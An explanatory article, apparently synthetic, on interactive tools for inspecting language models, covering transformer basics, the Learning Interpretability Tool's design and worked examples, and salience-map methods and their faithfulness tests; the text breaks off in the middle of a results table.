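# Interactive tools for inspecting language models

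## Language models and the questions people ask of them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what could come next in a text or fill a gap in it. An interactive inspection tool is a program for studying such a model. The user loads the model, gives it a sentence, looks at several displays of the prediction and what produced it, then changes something and looks again. The best-known general example is the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google released in 2020 and later renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool. Newer tools, such as the website Neuronpedia, focus on the internal workings of large models.

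People need tools for inspecting language models because nobody writes a model's rules by hand. Training sets the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, and an engineer who reads them directly learns almost nothing about why the model responded to a given sentence as it did.

### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows how GPT-2 processes the unfinished sentence "Data visualization empowers users to". GPT-2 is a small OpenAI model from 2019 whose architecture resembles that of its much larger successors.

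The model's software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Most words in this sentence are single tokens, but "empowers" becomes two, "em" and "powers". A lookup table gives each token an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2) that represents the token. The model adds a second list that encodes the token's position, so that word order affects its output. Embeddings are useful for much more than tokens, because any items represented by such lists can be compared by distance. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an engineer with an embedding of songs, who might check that "Whole Lotta Love" lies near "Stairway to Heaven" and that "Let It Go" does not.

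The lists then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer moves information between tokens by a mechanism called attention and then transforms each token's list separately. A token's activation at a layer is the list of numbers that layer outputs for it. By the last layer, the activation at "to" has little to do with the word "to" and serves mainly to predict the word after it.

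Attention is the work of attention heads, several in each layer. For each token a head computes three short lists from the current activation: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* that it may draw on, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the key, and softmax raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total. The head then mixes the values in those proportions. A token in GPT-2 can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, while a token in BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills blanks in complete sentences, can also draw on later ones. Some heads have an obvious function, such as linking every word to the word before it, but many don't. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*,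 counts 24 × 16 = 384 separate attention patterns, one per head, for every input to the larger version of BERT.

At the end the model converts the last activation into a score *z* for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which the user sets. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the same scores give "visualize" 73% and "create" 16% among the five leading candidates at a low temperature, and 22% and 21% at a high one. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole calculation.

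Many inspection methods also use gradients. A gradient measures how fast one number changes when others change a little. Suppose someone adds a tiny amount to the first of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "visualization" and leaves everything else alone. The probability of "visualize" moves slightly, and the size of that movement relative to the nudge is one entry of the gradient. The full gradient *g* has one entry for each of the 768 numbers, and software can compute all of them in a single backward pass through the network. For a small change δ to the embedding *e*,

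log *p*(*e* + δ) ≈ log *p*(*e*) + *g* · δ

Training uses the same calculation on the weights. When inspecting a model, the approximation is reliable only for small changes. Swapping one word for another is usually a large change in embedding space, so the approximation can be badly off.

### Classifiers, chat models and agents

Most of the early tools suit a fine-tuned classifier better than a chatbot. Fine-tuning means training a general model further on a narrower task. Here, the model learns from labelled examples to choose an answer from a short list. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) uses as its running example a BERT model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Such a model gives one answer per input, which is either right or wrong, with a single probability to explain.

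A generative chat model writes a 300-token reply by making 300 predictions in a row. Each prediction depends on the tokens before it and usually on a random draw, so there is no single number to account for when someone asks why the model wrote the reply. The question is harder still for an agent, which is a chat model that runs in a loop and can search, execute code or send messages. Its transcript, the full record of the run including tool calls, can be very long, and an account of one token may explain very little of it.

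The software is also divided between classification and generation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists three packages for estimating the importance of input words that centre on classification (Transformers Interpret, ferret and Ecco) and one, Inseq, that is specifically for generative models. Researchers still build tools for classifiers. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, which relates patterns inside a text classifier to the classifier's errors. But evidence that a display works for a two-way sentiment label is weak evidence that it works for an agent.

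### What counts as an inspection tool

Interactive inspection tools belong to the field of visual analytics, which *A Deep User Interface for Exploring LLaMa* (2025) describes as combining visualization, human interaction and data analysis to support reasoning. Each tool applies this combination to one trained model at a time. It shows the model's output on text the user picks, with evidence about how that output arose, and updates when the user selects or changes something. The displays are usually linked views, so a selection in one carries over to the others.

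*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows how an analyst can trace a translation error to its source. A model has translated a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark ("dunkel") in the streets as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets." The analyst looks up the training sentences whose internal state most resembles the model's state at "dunkel". Most of them use the word in the same sense, so the model seems to have encoded it properly. The attention display connects the right German word to the right place in the English, and the list of next-word probabilities puts "to" barely ahead of "dark". The last display shows the search procedure, which keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations at each step, and none of those it kept includes "dark". When the analyst clicks on "dark" to force it in, the model produces the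 correct translation, so the error came from too narrow a search.

Interactive tools get confused with code libraries, which supply the calculations but leave users to inspect the results themselves. Inseq is a library. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a web application that calls Inseq, draws the results as heatmaps and has a second model summarise them in plain language. A programmer could get the same underlying numbers without ELIA. Some projects are both library and interactive tool. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) supplies web displays, but researchers can also run its methods in bulk without them.

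A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to score a model. BiDAF, a question-answering network from 2016, picks out exactly the right words 68% of the time on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. That score is useful for ranking BiDAF against its rivals, but it doesn't show which questions make up the other 32% or what they have in common.

Teaching animations look the most like inspection tools, but someone using an inspection tool wants to learn about the particular model on the screen. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) is a clear example of a teaching animation. The visitor picks a prompt from a prepared list and plays, pauses or steps through a recording of what a model computed. Transformer Explainer is harder to place, because it runs a live GPT-2 in the browser and accepts any text. Cho and colleagues still class it apart from expert tools, which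 seems right because it displays one layer and one head at a time and uses GPT-2 as an example of transformers in general. Their study with 90 participants accordingly measured how well people came to understand transformers.

### Four questions, and the access they need

Tenney and colleagues built LIT around three questions: why a model made a particular prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens under a controlled change in the input.

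To examine why a model makes a prediction, Wallace and colleagues gave BERT the sentence "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". BERT filled the blank with "nurse" at 47.1%, "woman" at 16.4% and "doctor" at 10.0%. The gradient highlighted "her" and "emergency" as the important words, which suggests a gender stereotype. That explanation still needs testing, because the gradient measures sensitivity only at that one sentence and does not show how BERT got from "her" to "nurse".

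The other two questions are easiest to follow in a single case, from *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019). Four of the ten specialists in its user study suspected that BiDAF gets distracted by other items of the same type as the answer, for example giving the wrong person when asked for a person. A search found 192 such errors, including dates, places and other types, which made up 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors. Counting the successes as well showed that these rival items hardly hurt accuracy on average. When the right answer is a name, date or similar item, BiDAF is exactly right 80% of the time, and it is still right 79% of the time when the passage also contains a rival item of the same type. Anyone who reads only the mistakes will miss this, and it was common to read only a few of them. Ten published error analyses that Wu and colleagues surveyed had each looked at between 50 and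 200 errors, often under 5% of the total.

They then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with "#". BiDAF switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases and to a different wrong one in 29%. In the other 23%, it still chose the same spot, even though it now contained only "#". So rivals explain around half of these errors, and probably most of the 29% as well, since the new wrong answer there was almost always another rival of the same type. The errors in the other 23% have some other cause.

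A fourth question, what is represented inside the model, has grown in importance since LIT appeared. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) had already asked in *LSTMVis* what information a network captures in its hidden states. Researchers now usually look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. To find them, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few such directions. Collections of features have grown so large that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents a tool, Concept Explorer, just for browsing them. In all of this work, being able to read a property off the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it, and only an intervention can settle whether it does.

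Which of these questions a person can investigate depends on their access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Some access falls between the two, for instance when a company also reveals the output probabilities. Finding weak spots and testing edits require only black-box access. Studying representations requires white-box access, or an arrangement in which outsiders can run any computation on the model but can't copy it. Either kind of access allows some study of the "why" question, because one can estimate a word's importance from gradients or by deleting the word and seeing what happens. Outsiders who can reach a commercial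 model only through its chat window therefore can't use most of the newer tools.

### The tools before and after LIT

The first of these tools, LSTMVis (June 2016), was designed only for recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and carry a list of numbers forward from each word to the next. Users could mark a phrase and find other passages that produced a similar pattern in those numbers. The Embedding Projector (November 2016) drew embeddings as a cloud of points that users could rotate and search, but it could not compare two embeddings, such as those from successive versions of a model. Seq2Seq-Vis (April 2018) covered every stage of a translation and worked only for models with those stages. Vig's BertViz (June 2019) displayed the attention heads of BERT and GPT-2 but gave users no way to alter the model and test whether a pattern mattered. Google's What-If Tool (July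 2019) let users edit examples and compare groups for almost any kind of model. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues deliberately designed it to treat models as black boxes (*The What-If Tool*, 2019), so it did not show their internals. Errudite (July 2019) let users find and rewrite whole groups of examples, but *iSEA* (2022) criticizes it for requiring users to guess the cause of an error before they could search for it. AllenNLP Interpret (September 2019) explained predictions only one at a time.

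By 2020, someone with a misbehaving text model might need several of these programs, and Tenney and colleagues estimated that moving between them could take days. Wexler and Tenney (2020) present the *Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* as the What-If Tool's successor for language, with explanations, group measurements and edited inputs in one browser window. Much of the later work examined the model's internals. *LM-Debugger* (2022) let users trace a prediction through a transformer's internal layers and intervene there. Because a model can have thousands of heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons, *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) showed only those relevant to one prediction. Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer were organized around features instead. New model designs keep requiring new tools. *MoEXViz* (November 2026) covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few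 of many sub-networks and which BertViz and Transformer Explainer do not support.

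## How the Language Interpretability Tool works

LIT consists of a Python server (the back end) and a web page (the front end). The server holds the models and data and does most of the calculation. The web page displays the results in the user's browser and requests new ones from the server as needed. Tenney and colleagues describe LIT's simplest use as a demo page where the user enters a sentence and sees the prediction. LIT becomes more useful when the user also loads an evaluation set, a collection of examples with known right answers, because all the displays can then refer to the same examples.

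### One selection across many displays

The web page consists of panels called modules, each with one function. The 2020 version came with ten. The data table lists the examples, and the embeddings module plots them as points in three dimensions. The confusion matrix counts how often the model assigned each class to examples of each true class. Correct predictions are on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of error. Other modules show accuracy scores, attention weights, or salience maps, which colour each input token by its estimated importance.

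The modules communicate only through a shared layer of the front end, which records the model, dataset and examples the user has selected. The modules update when that record changes. For example, if the user draws a loop around a cluster of points in the embeddings module, the data table highlights the same examples and the metrics table calculates the model's accuracy on them.

The *UI Guide* from PAIR, the Google research group behind LIT, distinguishes two levels of selection. The current selection can contain any number of examples, and the metrics table uses all of them. The primary selection is one example within that group, and modules that can handle only a single example, such as the salience map, use it. Someone who has selected 40 errors can therefore use the arrow buttons to step through their salience maps while the accuracy figures still cover the whole group.

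When the user edits a sentence, LIT keeps the original and saves the edited version as a new example directly below it in the data table, with a record of which example it came from. The user can then pin the original to see its prediction and salience map next to those of the edited version. Users can also save any selection as a named slice.

### The server's components

Tenney and colleagues divide the contents of the server into five types of component:

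- A model takes examples and returns predictions.
- A dataset is a list of examples.
- An interpreter takes a model and some examples and computes something about them, such as a salience map.
- A generator is an interpreter that returns new examples, for instance by replacing "great" with "terrible".
- A metric is an interpreter that returns a score for a whole list of examples, such as accuracy.

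Version 1.0, in 2023, stopped treating metrics as a kind of interpreter and gave them a category of their own, according to PAIR's *Releases*.

The browser tracks what the user is looking at, while the server stores the model's predictions. After the model has processed an example once, every module that needs the result can reuse it. This makes it practical to explore a model like BERT or GPT-2 interactively, because rerunning thousands of examples after each click would be far too slow.

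The Python components also work without the web page, so a user who notices something in the browser can repeat the calculation in a script. This makes it easier for others to check the finding.

### How a spec determines which displays appear

Models differ in their inputs and outputs. A translation model has no class probabilities to put in a confusion matrix, and a model behind a company's web service usually provides no gradients. To avoid writing a separate version of LIT for every combination, Tenney and colleagues had each model and dataset declare a spec, which is a list of named fields and their types. These types are more informative than Python's own, which class both a sentence and a class label as strings, whereas a spec marks the sentence as text and the label as a category.

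PAIR's *LIT Python API* illustrates this with textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). One record in the dataset has four fields:

| Field | Declared type | Value | Does the model require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| premise | text | "Buffet and a la carte available." | yes |
| hypothesis | text | "It has a buffet." | yes |
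| label | category (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | entailment | no |
| genre | category | travel | no |

The model's input spec requires a premise and a hypothesis. The dataset's spec contains both fields, so LIT accepts the model and dataset as compatible. The model's output spec defines a single field with probabilities for the three classes and identifies "label" as the field that holds the correct answer.

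For this record, the model returns 0.967, 0.024 and 0.009. The output spec gives the order of the classes, so LIT can display the first number as a 96.7% probability of entailment. The spec also points to "label", so LIT can mark the prediction as correct and include the record in the accuracy figures.

Each module runs the same kind of check before it appears on the page. This entailment model returns only probabilities, so the user gets a confusion matrix and a metrics table but no attention display. LIME, which estimates the importance of words by removing some of them and querying the model again, also works because it needs no access to the model's internals. The wrapper is the Python code that connects the model to LIT. If the developer extends it to return the tokens and their gradients as well, gradient-based salience maps become available without any change to the web page. The model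 never receives the genre field, but the user can still break accuracy down by genre and see whether the model does worse on travel guides than on fiction.

These checks cover only the form of the data, so they don't verify that the numbers are right. PAIR's *Components and Features* explains that LIT leaves the gradient calculation to the wrapper and that the developer chooses which output to take the gradient of. If a wrapper returned gradients for the wrong class in the right format, LIT would accept them and draw a normal-looking salience map. PAIR's optional validation step, which compares actual values with the spec for the first example, a 5% sample or the whole dataset, would also miss this error.

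### Six user journeys

Tenney and colleagues describe six "user journeys", by which they mean common tasks that people can combine in any order.

1. Explore the dataset. The user sorts and searches the data table, or rotates the embedding plot to look for clusters.
2. Find interesting examples. The user might select an error cell in the confusion matrix, a group of points far from the rest, or all examples whose scores lie in a certain range.
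3. Explain the model's behaviour on one example, with salience maps or attention displays.
4. Generate new examples, either by typing an edit or by running an automatic generator, such as one that translates a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase.
5. Compare two models on the same example, or one model on two examples. LIT duplicates the relevant modules and shows them side by side.
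6. Compute metrics for the whole dataset, for the current selection, or for slices.

In one of the paper's examples, the user loads two sentiment classifiers and sets the confusion matrix to compare their predictions with each other instead of with the true labels. Clicking an off-diagonal cell selects the sentences on which the two disagree. For one such sentence, the gradient-based salience maps highlight the same tokens for both classifiers, yet one of them gets the sentiment wrong. The salience maps alone would not have revealed that the models differed, so it helps to see the predictions next to them.

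### The gangster-movie example

In the paper's most complete demonstration, Tenney and colleagues test how well a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. They search a data table of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank for the word "not" and find 56 examples. The metrics table shows that the model classifies all 56 correctly, which surprises them, and they want to know whether the model is really that robust.

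They pick out one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience maps suggest that "not" and "ultimate" are important to the prediction. They then use the editor to make two changed versions:

| Sentence | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | negative (correct) |
| It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | strongly positive |
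| It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie. | mildly positive |

Deleting "not" reverses the prediction, and so does replacing "ultimate" with "worst", so the model's output on this sentence depends on both words. The model also can't be following a rule that any sentence with "not" is negative, since it classifies the third sentence, which contains "not", as positive.

The results also make it unlikely that the model just adds up a fixed score for each word. Suppose it did, with a total above zero meaning a positive review. Let *n*, *u* and *w* be the scores of "not", "ultimate" and "worst", and let *b* be the score of the rest of the sentence. The original sentence and the "worst" version then give

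*b* + *n* + *u* < 0 and *b* + *n* + *w* > 0,

which together imply *w* > *u*. In other words, "worst" would have to be a more positive word than "ultimate". A sentiment classifier that is right on all 56 test sentences is unlikely to have learned that, so BERT is probably combining "not" with the word it applies to. A fourth sentence, "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie", would have tested this directly. If the model called it negative, the additive explanation would be dead. Tenney and colleagues don't report trying it.

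The paper also doesn't report changing a word that the salience maps had marked as unimportant, though replacing "gangster" with "detective" would have been an obvious choice. Without such a control, the edits confirm that "not" and "ultimate" matter, but not that the maps were right to rank them above the other words, because almost any edit might have changed the prediction. The paper describes the changes only as "strongly" and "mildly" positive, without giving the probabilities, so readers can't compare their sizes.

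The perfect score on the 56 sentences is weaker evidence about negation than it looks. Many reviews that contain "not" also contain other words that indicate the sentiment, so a model could classify them correctly while ignoring "not". The sample is also small, and a model that fails on 5% of such sentences would still get all 56 right about one time in eighteen. Searching for "not" as a separate word also misses many other forms of negation, such as "never", "hardly" and "isn't".

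The example shows that the model handles negation sensibly in one sentence and makes no mistakes in a modest sample of similar ones. That is a reasonable result for a few minutes' work, but it is weak evidence that the classifier understands negation. A later Google tutorial on deploying a LIT demo repeats the search and the salience map but leaves out both edits, so its readers practise forming the hypothesis but not testing it.

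### What linked views add

A programmer could get the same numbers from separate scripts, but LIT's linked views keep all the displays on the same examples and the same model without any copying by hand, so answering each new question takes a click or two.

The technique is much older than LIT. UNH VisLab's *Cross View Brushing* explains it with a chain of shops shown on a map and in a plot of revenue against operating costs. An analyst who wants to know where the most profitable shops are selects them in the plot, and the map highlights their locations. The analyst couldn't find this out from either display alone. In 2000 North and Shneiderman presented a system called Snap that let people link displays of their own data in this way without programming.

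LIT's equivalent of the map and the plot is usually a display of one example and a display of many. Wexler and Tenney wanted users to be able to form a hypothesis from a single case and then check it over a dataset. The gangster-movie example stops before the check, but the user could do it in LIT. The single sentence suggests the hypothesis that the model relies on "not" whenever the word appears. To check this, the user selects all 56 examples and runs the word replacer with an instruction such as "not -> really", which creates a new version of each sentence. The user corrects the labels where the meaning has changed, adds the new examples to the dataset, and selects them all through a menu option for examples derived from the current selection. The metrics table then shows the model's accuracy on the altered sentences. If the model still classifies most of the formerly negative reviews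 as negative, it was probably relying on other words all along, and its perfect score had little to do with negation.

Correcting the labels is easy to forget, and PAIR's guide warns about it. If "good" becomes "terrible" but the label stays positive, LIT will count the model's correct answer as an error.

A user who can try fifty selections in an hour will probably find a group on which the model does badly by chance, and LIT doesn't count how many groups the user tried first. It is also unclear how much time the linked views save, because Tenney and colleagues support their design with case studies and report no experiment comparing people using LIT with people using separate tools.

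### Limits

The 2020 version of LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once. PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* now gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the speed of the server and of the user's own computer. The limit exists because LIT is interactive, so it needs predictions for the entire dataset when the page loads, and the browser then has to draw all the examples. PAIR suggests that people with more data load a sample, which works well for finding common errors but can miss rare ones. If a model fails on 50 examples out of a million, a random sample of 10,000 will probably include none of them.

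LIT is a tool for finished models. It doesn't monitor training, so it can't alert a developer when a model starts to develop an unwanted behavior. A developer could save copies of the model at several stages of training and load them side by side, but LIT keeps its models in memory, which limits how many fit on one machine.

The other limitation in the paper comes from a deliberate choice to make LIT work with any model that can run from Python, whichever framework its developers used. As a result, LIT has no built-in access to the model's internals. Libraries tied to one framework, such as AllenNLP Interpret, or Captum for PyTorch, can access them more directly. For example, the salience method integrated gradients measures gradients at a series of points between a neutral input and the real one, so the model's wrapper in LIT has to accept altered embeddings as well as ordinary text. This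 only requires extra programming, and Wexler (2020), in *LIT website with demos and LIT version 0.2 released*, announced support for the method that November.

LIT loses more functions when there is no live model. It can still display a stored table of predictions for browsing, but edits and LIME stop working because they need the model's output on new text.

### From version 0.4 to version 1.3.1

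Version 0.4 added preliminary support for images and tables in 2021. In *[LIT v0.5 Release] Learning Interpretability Tool*, Wang (2022) announced that the L in LIT would stand for "Learning", to reflect the wider range of data. PAIR's FAQ describes the support for images and tables as good, while *Learning Interpretability Tool*, the project's front page, still calls it preliminary.

The bigger change was the move from classifiers to generative models. Version 1.1 added Sequence Salience, a module for debugging prompts. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The module colours the parts of a prompt according to their estimated influence on a chosen part of the reply, and it works with Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2, whose weights anyone can download. Version 1.3 brought prompt debugging to Google's cloud service,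 and its release notes list Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral together as models that users can now "interpret".

LIT can test Gemini only as a black box. Google's *LLM prompt debugging with the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) on GCP* states that Sequence Salience works only with models that users host themselves. With Gemini, LIT sends a prompt to Google's servers and gets text back. The user can edit prompts, compare replies side by side and compute two scores, BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference text. These scores suit translation and summarisation, but they are a poor guide to the quality of a chatbot's answer, since a good answer may share few words with the reference.

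Even for self-hosted models, the default settings allow only 512 tokens for the prompt and reply combined. Users can raise this limit, but the default suggests that the developers had short texts in mind, and the transcript of an agent's run is often far longer.

Google released the latest version of the tool's package on 20 December 2024, according to its *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024). At the start of December 2026, *lit-nlp*, a page on the open-source software tracker ecosyste.ms, still listed 1.3.1 as the current release. Developers were still changing the code on 11 May 2025, according to a separate ecosyste.ms record, and the package had 6,641 downloads in the month before the December listing, although automated systems probably account for some of those. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the code repository, describes the tool as "under active development by a small team", but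 "active" looks out of date after almost two years without a release.

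## Salience maps: estimating how much each word counted

A salience map colours each input token according to a score that estimates how much the token counted towards one output of the model. This output, *F*, can be the score of the class "positive", the probability of a particular next token, or any other single number the model computes. The colouring does not show which method produced the scores, and the methods often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used LIT to draw four maps of one film-review sentence for one BERT sentiment classifier, each with a different method. The token "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence under one method, the lowest under two others and a middling score under the fourth. A developer could not have determined from these maps whether the classifier had learned to associate certain names with praise.

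### How the methods calculate a score

The simplest methods use only the gradient. For token *i* this is a list, written ∇ᵢ*F*, with one entry for each number in the token's embedding, and the map needs a single score. The gradient norm is the length of that list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

score(*i*) = ‖∇ᵢ*F*‖

A high score means that some small change to the token's embedding would change *F* a lot. The score is never negative, so the map can't show whether a word pushed the prediction up or down. Gradient times input does have a sign. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding *e*ᵢ and adds up the products:

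score(*i*) = ∇ᵢ*F* · *e*ᵢ

Both methods can fail when a model is already very confident. Suppose *F* = min(*x*, 1), so that *F* rises with *x* until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, and both methods give *x* a score of zero, even though *F* would be 0 without it. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem. The user picks a baseline *b*, an input that stands for the absence of information, and the software averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

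score(*i*) = (*e*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ*F*(*b* + α(*e* − *b*)) dα

The model receives the baseline at α = 0 and the real input at α = 1. In practice, the software averages the gradient over perhaps 100 points instead of solving the integral. In the example with *F* = min(*x*, 1) and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores of all the tokens always add up to *F*(*e*) − *F*(*b*), a property called completeness.

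A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. The 2017 paper suggests an embedding of zeros, which is not the embedding of any word. Other researchers use the embedding of a padding, mask or unknown-word token.

For LIME, the software makes, say, 1,000 copies of the sentence with a random selection of tokens masked or deleted in each, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear formula to the results:

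*F* ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if the copy still contains token *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Copies that resemble the original more closely have more influence on the fit. The weight *w*ᵢ is the token's score.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when it receives only the tokens in the set *S*, with a baseline in place of the others. Now add the *n* tokens one at a time in some order and note how much *v* changes when token *i* joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

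φᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Shapley values are complete too, but a sentence of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, so the popular SHAP software estimates them from a sample. Gradient methods take far less computation, since the gradient norm and gradient times input need only one backward pass through the network. Google's tutorial on debugging Gemma describes LIME and SHAP as potentially more robust but much more computationally intensive. The extra computation is a serious drawback in a tool that should respond to a click.

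### One function and three sets of scores

The toy function *F* = *x*₁*x*₂ shows how much the choice of method matters. Its output is 6 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

The gradient for each input is the value of the other, so it is 3 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂. Gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for *x*₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for *x*₂. For integrated gradients, the line from the baseline runs through the points (2α, 3α). Along this line, the gradient for *x*₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 3. The gradient for *x*₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3.

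| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Sum | What the score measures here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 | Change in *F* per unit, for a tiny change in this input |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 | Loss if this input alone fell to zero |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | This input's share of the output |

Of the three methods, only integrated gradients gives scores that add up to the output. (Shapley values do too. The first input added contributes nothing and the second contributes 6, so each averages 3 over the two orders.) None of these scores is a mistake. The gradient, which favours *x*₁, shows which input to nudge. The score of 6 shows how much the output would drop if *x*₁ were deleted. Integrated gradients would underestimate that drop by half, because it follows a convention of splitting the credit evenly when the product needs both inputs.

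The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), where *F* is 1, integrated gradients gives *x*₁ a score of 2 and *x*₂ a score of 3, so *x*₂ now appears more important, although the model and the input have not changed.

Supporters of integrated gradients defend it with axioms, such as the rule that two networks computing the same function must get the same scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that several sets of axioms lead to this method, but that each set assumes the general type of method and the straight-line path in advance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores. Agreement between two such methods may therefore come from their shared assumptions, so it is weak evidence that either method fits the user's question.

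### Sequence Salience: maps for generated text

A generated reply consists of many predictions, so a user of Sequence Salience first clicks on a target span to explain, which can be a single word, a sentence or several passages. The software feeds the prompt and the reply through the model as fixed text, measures how improbable the target tokens are under the model, and calculates the gradient of that number with respect to every earlier token, including those in the reply. It can score each token by gradient norm or by gradient times input. The target can also be a reply that the model didn't write, so a developer can type in the answer they had hoped for and see which parts of the prompt influence its probability.

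A map of several hundred tokens is hard to read, so users can group the tokens into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs. A group's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Under the gradient norm, which is never negative, this favours long groups. A 40-token sentence with 0.01 per token gets 0.40 and outranks a three-token instruction with 0.10 per token, which gets 0.30. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look too important, though in their informal experience this has not been a major problem. The sum can also differ from the effect of the group as a whole. In the toy case, gradient times input would give the pair of inputs a score of 12, but removing both lowers the output by only 6.

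The main example is a prompt that asks Gemma to recommend dishes to restaurant customers and includes three worked examples for it to imitate. For a customer who likes cheese and can't eat eggs, Gemma writes that a quiche Lorraine is "worth trying". The developer selects that sentence as the target and groups the prompt by sentence. One strongly coloured line, from a worked example about onion soup, is the correct statement that the soup contains onions, which that customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, apparently because someone copied and pasted it from another example. When Google's tutorial changes the faulty line to "Avoid", Gemma advises against the quiche, although it gives the reason that the customer dislikes eggs and cheese.

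The map was useful because it sent the developer to the right part of the prompt. But the highlighted line was correct. The developer found the faulty line by reading on, and only editing it showed that it mattered. According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a longer tutorial on the same prompt, the map looks much the same after the correction, even though the recommendation has reversed. Later in the tutorial, the developer moves two added instructions further down the prompt, which changes the map dramatically but leaves the recommendation about the same. In a third case, about a snack booth's earnings, deleting some calculator notation makes the map focus sharply on the relevant numbers, but Gemma still gets the sum wrong.

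So the map and the answer can each change while the other stays the same. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and recommend them as a guide to what is probably important.

### Testing maps against the model

Testing a map for faithfulness is difficult because nobody knows what the correct map of a real network looks like. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, began with the minimum requirement that a map should change when the model does. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so that it learned no real connection between pictures and labels.

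Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. An analyst judging by eye could have mistaken a map from a randomized network for a real explanation.

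Passing this test only means that the map depends on the model somehow. Bastings and colleagues devised a more demanding test for text. They inserted invented tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that the tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token was enough. In another, that token counted only if a second one was also present, and in the last, the label depended on the order of two tokens. These synthetic examples made each training set 20% larger.

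The models trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7% on test sets where only the planted tokens could predict the label. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same test sets, no better than guessing. The models trained on the mixture must therefore have been using the planted tokens, so a faithful map should rank those tokens at the top. Precision is the share of the top one or two places that the planted tokens occupy. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network.

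| Method | BERT | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
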